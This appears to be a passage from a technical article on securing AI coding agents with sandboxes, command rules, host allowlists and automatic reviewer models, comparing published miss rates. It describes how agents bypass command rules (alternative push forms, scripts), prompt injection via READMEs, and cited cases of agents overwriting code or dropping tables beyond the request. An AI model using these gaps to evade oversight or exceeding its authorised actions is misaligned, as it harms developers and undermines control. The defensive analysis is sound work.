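A narrower role is the best answer, and Amazon's own explanation supports it. But Amazon apparently thought the role was already narrow, when it had more permissions than people expected. Everyone involved would have known the principle of least privilege, but it wouldn't have helped until somebody checked the configuration.

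That is a reason to have a second control that doesn't depend on the same configuration. Amazon has since added mandatory peer review for access to production, the systems that customers use. This brings back a human check, but Amazon doesn't say whether reviewers approve each change or only the access. If they approve only the access, they could grant an engineer's reasonable request and never see the agent's decision to delete something.

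### What a list of permitted hosts controls

OpenAI uses Codex internally with a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval when the agent tries to contact an unfamiliar one. The published example allows OpenAI's domains and a Microsoft login page, and blocks Pastebin, a site where anyone can post text.

A program usually connects to a permitted host through a proxy. The proxy checks the host's name against the list of permitted hosts and, if it matches, relays encrypted data between the program and the host. An ordinary proxy of this kind has the host's name and can measure how much data passes through. Because the data is encrypted, the proxy can't read which file the program requests, which account it uses or whether the request is to read or delete something.

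| What the agent's command does | Does the list control it? |
|---|---|
| Sends the shop's code to an unknown website | Yes, it blocks the connection |
| Uses the cloud token when the provider isn't on the list | Yes, the command can't reach the provider |
| Deletes storage when the provider is on the list | No, reading and deleting use the same host |
| Uploads the shop's code to an attacker's account with the same provider | No, both accounts use the same host |

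A process can't use a credential if it can't reach the service that accepts it, so a short list of allowed hosts also limits the damage from tokens the developer has forgotten about.

The last row has the same weakness as a list that permits `github.com`. The attacker doesn't need the developer's token, because a README with injected instructions could include a token for the attacker's own storage account.

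Large cloud providers often use separate host names for different services and regions, so a careful list of allowed hosts can include storage in one region and exclude the database service. But the list can't make finer distinctions within the storage service.

To distinguish individual operations, the proxy has to decrypt and interpret the requests. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that checks web requests rather than clicks. However the agent moves around the page, it has to send a request to post a comment or make a payment, and the request identifies the action. Website operators help supply the information about what each request means. Agent Baseline's *The Secure Software Factory* (2026) sets a similar goal for coding agents, defining the network boundary in terms of "which systems and operations" an agent can reach.

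Building a proxy that can tell reading from deleting is much more work than listing hosts. Web requests have a method, such as GET for reading or DELETE for deleting, but many services use POST for both, so the proxy needs to know each service's own format. It would also need different code for a database connection or a push over SSH, because neither is a web request.

### Naming the action in a command rule

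Command rules can distinguish between some operations that operating-system permissions cannot. A developer can forbid `terraform apply` and allow `terraform plan`, although both need the same local permissions. Terraform, Git and similar tools have separate names for the operations their users care about, and a command rule can use those names.

One of OpenAI's published example rules lets Codex run `gh pr view` and `gh pr list`, which display proposed code changes on GitHub. Another allows `kubectl get`, `kubectl describe` and `kubectl logs`, which inspect programs running on a cluster of servers, but doesn't cover `kubectl delete`. The allowed commands run outside the sandbox without approval, so the developer can investigate a fault with few interruptions.

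People who don't control the remote service can also use command rules. The developer of the web shop may not be allowed to create a new role in the company's cloud account, and a request for one could take weeks, but they can add a rule against `terraform apply` in a minute.

The trouble is that the agent can request the same action in other ways. Suppose the developer wants to keep it from publishing to the `release` branch and forbids `git push origin release`. The company has also given the agent an identity that may push only to test branches and may not merge anything into `release`:

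| How the agent tries to publish | Does the command rule stop it? | Does the code server stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| `git push origin release` | Yes | Yes |
| `git push origin HEAD:release` | No | Yes |
| `git push`, while working on `release` | No | Yes |
| A Python script that runs the first command | No | Yes |
| A request to the code server's API | No | Yes |
| `gh pr merge`, which merges an approved change | No | Yes |

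A broader rule against `git push *` would catch the pushes in the second and third rows but would also block pushes to the test branch. A longer list would still miss some commands, as denylists usually do. The server stops all six requests because they all have to reach it, and it checks the requested change and the agent's identity regardless of how the agent produced the request. If the agent uses the developer's own key, the right-hand column changes to "No" wherever the developer has permission.

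A command can also be more dangerous than its name suggests. Some teams deploy every branch to a public test site, so a push to a branch named `invoice-fix` may publish more than the developer realizes. In PostgreSQL, a command that starts with `SELECT` can call a stored function that deletes rows. A Terraform configuration can run other programs during `terraform plan`.

OpenAI's rules have a smaller version of this problem. The rule that allows `kubectl get` also allows `kubectl get secrets -o yaml`. That command only reads, but if the engineer's account can read secrets on that cluster, it prints stored passwords in a form that anyone can decode. `gh pr view` is harmless to GitHub, but it can bring a stranger's text, including an injected instruction, into the agent's prompt. I wouldn't call either rule a mistake, since engineers need these commands constantly, but a "read-only" command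 can still put the company at risk even though it changes nothing on the server.

Command rules can express a distinction that the operating system can't, but they can't necessarily enforce it. A rule that requires approval before `terraform apply` covers the command an honest agent will most likely type, but not a deployment script the team already has that runs the same command.

The company can make such a rule binding by putting the credential for publishing in a separate service, which offers the agent one operation, "publish this version", and asks a person for approval before carrying it out. The agent can't read the credential, and the code server rejects its attempts to publish by any other route. The rule still names the action in terms the developer understands, but now the service enforces it. Saltzer and Schroeder's protected subsystem works on the same principle.

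This suits a few well-defined operations, such as publishing a release or changing the production servers, but it would be a poor way to handle everything an agent might do in a shell. Christodorescu and colleagues describe two research systems, CaMeL and FIDES, in which the agent first writes its plan as code so that a checker can compare it with the user's goal before anything runs. They note that this design assumes tools with clear meanings. A "publish this version" tool meets that assumption, but a "run this Python script" tool does not, because the script could do almost anything.

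## How products combine rules with operating-system permissions

A product that combines these controls has to define what the agent's commands can access and when the agent must ask for approval. These two choices are independent. In Claude Code's manual mode with the sandbox off, the agent asks before running most commands, but an approved command can do anything the developer can. Another agent might run in a tight sandbox and never ask for approval.

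### One command under six Codex settings

Codex has a sandbox mode that controls what the agent can access and an approval policy that controls when it asks for approval. The `read-only` sandbox mode lets the agent look at files, `workspace-write` also lets it edit the project and run commands there, and `danger-full-access` removes the sandbox. Under the `untrusted` approval policy, Codex asks before running anything except reads it knows to be safe. Under `on-request`, it asks when it needs to leave the sandbox, and under `never` it doesn't ask.

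Suppose the invoice test needs Babel, a Python library that formats currency, and the model proposes `pip install babel`. The shop keeps its libraries inside `~/shop`, so the command needs to write there and connect to the internet. Going by OpenAI's description of the settings, this is what happens:

| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | `on-request` | Codex asks before running the command |
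| `read-only` | `never` | The installation fails, and Codex doesn't ask |
| `workspace-write` | `untrusted` | Codex asks before running the command |
| `workspace-write` | `on-request` | The sandbox blocks the connection, so Codex asks for more access |
| `workspace-write` | `never` | The connection fails, and the agent has to manage without Babel |
| `danger-full-access` | `never` | The command runs at once with all of the developer's access |

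Even with the same sandbox, the `untrusted` policy requires the user's approval to run pytest, while `on-request` lets it run without a prompt because the tests don't need to leave the sandbox.

Pip sometimes runs code from a package while installing it. If the developer approves the installation by letting the command run outside the sandbox, that code gets the developer's full access, not just an internet connection.

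When Codex starts in a folder under version control, it recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request`, and elsewhere it recommends `read-only`. This makes sense because Git can restore a file the agent ruins, although it can't recover changes the developer hadn't committed.

### How OpenAI sets up Codex for its own staff

The configuration OpenAI published in May 2026 for its own staff permits only the `read-only` and `workspace-write` modes, not full access. To keep interruptions rare, the company uses a second model to review requests to leave the sandbox, in addition to the command rules and network policy described earlier. Codex's web searches use OpenAI's stored copies of pages instead of live ones.

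The configuration also makes `~/development` writable, so Codex can work in an engineer's usual project folders. If our developer kept both the shop and payroll projects there, an agent fixing the invoice could delete the payroll project without leaving the sandbox. OpenAI accepted this wider boundary to reduce the number of prompts.

OpenAI includes users' prompts in its own Codex logs, although Codex omits them by default. The company uses the logs to investigate alerts, measure how often the network sandbox blocks or interrupts work, and find settings that need adjusting. It hasn't published those measurements, so the configuration shows what one security team was willing to accept but not how many accidents it prevents.

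### Settings a developer can't change

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes how an organization can impose settings on Codex through requirements and managed defaults. A developer can change a managed default during a session, but Codex restores it at the next launch. Developers cannot override a requirement. If a developer asks for full access and a requirement forbids it, Codex switches to a permitted mode and tells them.

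Administrators can include command rules in the requirements, but those rules can only forbid a command or require approval. Codex combines them with the developer's own rules and applies the strictest match, so a developer can add restrictions but can't cancel the company's.

One of OpenAI's sample requirements forbids `rm` and suggests `git clean -fd` instead. But `git clean -fd` deletes untracked files and folders, which Git can't restore. An administrator who copied the rule would steer agents from `rm` to a command whose deletions may be harder to undo.

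On business plans, Codex can download requirements from OpenAI's servers and keep a copy, but if the download fails and there is no valid copy, it continues without them. A company that depends on a requirement should therefore also install it on each computer as a system file that ordinary users normally can't edit.

Different groups of staff can have different requirements, but Codex applies only the first group rule that matches. If the first rule restricts the sandbox for all engineers and a later one requires approvals for engineers with production access, those with production access get only the sandbox restriction.

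Even when an administrator's requirement reaches the machine, it may block only some ways of accessing a file. Administrators can forbid Codex to read `~/.ssh`, but on native Windows this requirement applies only to Codex's file tools, so a shell command can still read keys stored there.

Claude Code has a similar division. According to Anthropic, administrators can turn auto mode off for everyone, and bans in the permission rules apply even in the mode that skips prompts. Claude Code also ignores a project's settings file if the file would start a session in either of those modes. Otherwise, opening a stranger's repository could switch off the prompts.

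### Replacing the person with a model

Automatic reviewers answer some of the approval requests that would otherwise go to the developer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the company's version as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox stays the same, and a second Codex agent decides whether a command may cross the sandbox's boundary. The reviewer gets the user's messages and the main agent's visible updates, tool calls and tool output, and can run its own read-only checks.

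If the reviewer refuses, Codex tells the main agent why and instructs it to find a safer method or ask the user. Codex ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The developer can overrule a refusal for one retry, but the reviewer checks that retry too and can refuse it again.

Claude Code's auto mode works with or without a sandbox. It suspends very broad permissions, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the riskiest commands skip review. Unlike Codex's reviewer, Claude Code's doesn't receive the output of earlier commands, so it can lack useful facts, such as who owns a job the agent is trying to cancel.

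Claude Code now starts interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan, but its sandbox is still off by default. For many users, the reviewer is therefore the main barrier between the agent and the rest of the laptop. In Codex, the reviewer only checks actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. In four of those seven cases, the agent then found a safer way to continue.

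### How often the reviewers are wrong

The companies have published these results for their own reviewers:

| Reviewer and date | What it judged | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March | 10,000 real tool calls by employees | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Claude Code, March | 52 real actions that went beyond the request | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code, March | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
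| Claude Code, August | 1,053 dangerous commands in a test environment | Missed 11% |
| Codex, April | Real requests to leave the sandbox (number not published) | Refused 0.9% |
| Codex, April | Synthetic actions that went beyond the request (number not published) | Missed 9.7% |
| Codex, April | Synthetic prompt injections (number not published) | Missed 0.7% |

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 0.9% counts refusals of requests that users had approved, and some of those refusals may have been right, since people approve things they shouldn't. Codex's result on prompt injections leaves out destructive deletions and data tampering. With those included, Codex missed 9.8%, though Trębacz and colleagues say most of the misses weren't serious.

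Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to compare the two products on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer. Little of Claude's result is due to the reviewer, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Claude models, on average, without one. Codex's reviewer made a larger difference, as the success rate was 19.03% without it. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

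An independent test gave much worse results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code (a coding agent from Alibaba) on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files. The requests were deliberately vague. For example, the agent was told to delete old files from some experiments, but not that it was allowed to delete only the user's own files.

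The researchers recorded each reviewer's decisions. They then added to each request a sentence spelling out the limits, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| | Missed forbidden actions | Blocked permitted actions | Missed, with limits stated | Blocked permitted, with limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 | 19 of 52 | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 | 12 of 116 | 20–26% | 3% |
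| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 | 15 of 49 | 20% | 2% |

(Each reviewer judged its own agent's actions, so the rows don't rank the products.)

With the original requests, Codex's reviewer blocked 7% of the forbidden actions and 10% of the permitted ones, so its refusals were almost no indication of whether an action was allowed. The test was harsh, though, because 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A human reviewer who didn't know the limit would have missed many of them too. A stronger model didn't help Codex or Qwen Code.

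Stating the limits also changed what the agents tried to do. When all three repeated the 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed a forbidden action. This is encouraging, but Yang and colleagues took the sentences from the benchmark's answer key. A developer writing them without one will leave some limits out.

Anthropic found a related weakness in its own reviewer. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force-push.

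### Neither a fixed rule nor a system permission

A command rule always produces the same result for the same command, but the results from Claude Code's reviewer can vary. Yang and colleagues ran the reviewer three times on the same 24 forbidden actions, with the original requests included, and it missed 13, then 10, then 16.

A reviewer's answer also depends on who seems to have asked for the action. *Ajar* (2026), which compares defences for agents, reports that auto mode allowed every call in the test when the instruction came from the user. This is partly intentional, since a reviewer that ignored the user's wishes would be useless. Anthropic has defined a category of actions that auto mode should never approve, including sending secrets to outsiders, but the model still has to recognize them.

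Operating-system permissions can restrict a command after it has been approved, but a reviewer can't. *Shall We Approve?* describes a case in which the user asked Claude Code to deploy a project by running `./tool`, a compiled program. Auto mode allowed the command because the user had asked for it, but the program also overwrote the project's source code. In another case, a requested database update dropped three tables. A reviewer that had a report of each command's actual effects blocked both commands, and the agent then found a safe way to finish each task. Adding the report raised the cost of a task from 1.7 to 1.9 cents.

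Codex's reviewer also can't stop damage inside the sandbox, because it reviews only commands that would cross the sandbox boundary. For example, the agent can delete `tests/test_invoice.py` without triggering a review.

### Zed's two checks and Madatha's five tiers

Zed uses tool permissions to decide whether an action may start and a sandbox to limit what the action can do once it's running. If a command needs more access, the agent has to give a reason, and the developer can allow one host or one folder for a single action, for the rest of the conversation or permanently. A sandboxed command can't write to the project's `.git` folder, even with the developer's approval.

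The sandbox covers only Zed's terminal and web-fetching tools, though. The rest of the editor runs outside it and may run code the agent has written. For example, Zed uses a language server, a program that analyses code as the developer types. In a Rust project, the agent can add code that the language server runs with the developer's access, even if the developer doesn't run a test or approve anything.

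Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, divides permissions by the agent's role instead. The proposed system, Rel(AI)Build, is a layer of ordinary code that checks an agent's configuration before a harness uses it. Each agent belongs to one of five tiers:

| Tier | Meant for | Can change files | Can use the shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Exploring and reviewing | No | No |
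| Scribe | Writing documentation | Only in listed folders | No |
| Operations | Git and deployment | Yes | Yes |
| Specialist | Coding and analysis | Yes | Yes |
| Orchestrator | Directing other agents | Yes | Yes |

If somebody gives a scribe a shell tool by mistake, the system refuses to install it. A denylist based on past attacks applies to every tier and blocks, for instance, downloading a script and running it in one step.

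Madatha checked that 237 agent definitions converted correctly into the formats of seven coding tools. Madatha then introduced 10 altered files, 15 agents with tools above their tier and 20 forbidden commands, and the system caught all of them. As Madatha points out, this shows only that the checks recognize violations written to trigger them. The tests don't measure how well the system would work with real agents or whether it would help developers.

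The tiers also differ from a sandbox in what they can enforce. Fixing the invoice takes a specialist because the agent has to run pytest, but the tier doesn't restrict which files pytest can open. The tiers also depend on the harness to enforce them. Claude Code enforces an agent's list of tools, but Madatha found that several others, including Codex, do little or nothing to enforce limits written into an agent's definition. Zed's sandbox, by contrast, limits what a running command can reach, regardless of whether the agent is supposed to be writing documentation or deploying the shop.

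### When another layer helps

Security engineers often recommend several layers of defence, so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose a command rule misses one dangerous push in five, and the code server's permissions miss one in ten. If the misses are unrelated, only one push in 50 gets past both. But if every push that gets past the permissions also gets past the rule, one in ten still succeeds, the same as with the permissions alone.

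Anthropic's August experiment shows how little a second layer can add. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and the human testers blocked 143, but the testers caught only six that auto mode had missed. Requiring both to approve each command would therefore have blocked 943. If their mistakes had been unrelated, we'd expect the testers to have caught about 16 of the 116 that auto mode missed. They caught fewer apparently because some commands were hard for both to identify as dangerous.

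A rule and a server permission are a better pair because they usually fail for different reasons. The rule fails when the agent words the command differently, and the permission fails when someone gives the agent's account too much access.

Layers that make different mistakes also block more harmless commands. If three layers each wrongly block a different 2% of the agent's 400 daily commands, the agent loses about 24 commands a day, instead of the eight it would lose if all three blocked the same ones.

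One layer can also turn off another. In the earlier example, the developer wrote a Codex profile named `shop` that hides the SSH key. According to OpenAI, if `sandbox_mode` appears in any settings file that Codex loads, Codex normally uses its older sandbox settings and ignores the profile. Adding `sandbox_mode = "workspace-write"` as an extra precaution would therefore make the key readable again.

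A layer of protection can also fail to run. If bubblewrap is missing on Linux, Zed may run a command without the sandbox and put a warning in the command's output, where a developer who has left the agent to work alone may not see it. That developer may be worse off than one who never had a sandbox and watched the agent. Adding layers therefore doesn't always improve safety. An extra layer is worth having if it catches something the others miss and somebody checks that it works.

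### Three set-ups for the web shop

The same shop needs different settings depending on where the agent runs and what it could damage.

| | Personal laptop | Disposable container | Company machine with production access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Fix the invoice test | Test a stranger's change | Investigate a live fault and prepare a fix |
| Files | `~/shop`; the rest of the home folder hidden | A copy of the shop | The project; keys and password files hidden |
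| Network for commands | Off | Off once the libraries are in place | Approved hosts only |
| Credentials for commands | None | None | The agent's own, read-only in production |
| Approval | To leave the sandbox | Never asks | To leave the sandbox; a second person for production changes |
| Who sets the limits | The developer | Whoever builds the container | An administrator |

On the laptop, the `shop` profile with `on-request` approval provides most of the protection. The developer should also forbid `git push` or require approval for it. The sandbox already blocks a push, so this rule matters only when a command runs outside it. A job this small should produce few prompts, and the developer can reasonably answer them in person. In Claude Code, the developer would have to turn on the sandbox and set `failIfUnavailable`. Neither product stops the agent from emptying the test, so the developer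 still has to read the changes.

OpenAI recommends turning off Codex's own sandbox in the container only for trusted projects. The container already protects the laptop, but hostile code could still steal Codex's login. For a stranger's change, the developer should install the libraries first and then run Codex with `workspace-write` and `never`. The tests then have no internet connection, though Codex can still contact the model. This requires a container that allows bubblewrap to work inside it.

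OpenAI's example container also keeps Codex's settings and command history in storage that outlasts the container. To make the container disposable, the developer has to delete that storage too. They should also read the agent's changes before running any of them on the laptop.

**On the company machine**, the administrator should use requirements to rule out full access, and should install them on the machine itself in case the download fails. An automatic reviewer can handle routine requests, such as fetching a library from a new host, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves. In Claude Code, a rule that requires approval for `terraform apply` triggers a prompt even in auto mode. It's safer, though, to make production changes through a separate service, like the one described earlier for publishing, and have a second person approve each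 change.

The administrator still needs to check the agent's own role, because Amazon's engineers had also expected theirs to be narrower than it was. The administrator can create an empty test environment under the same restrictions as production and try to delete it with the agent's credentials. If the deletion succeeds, then regardless of the rules in the settings file, the role is too broad.
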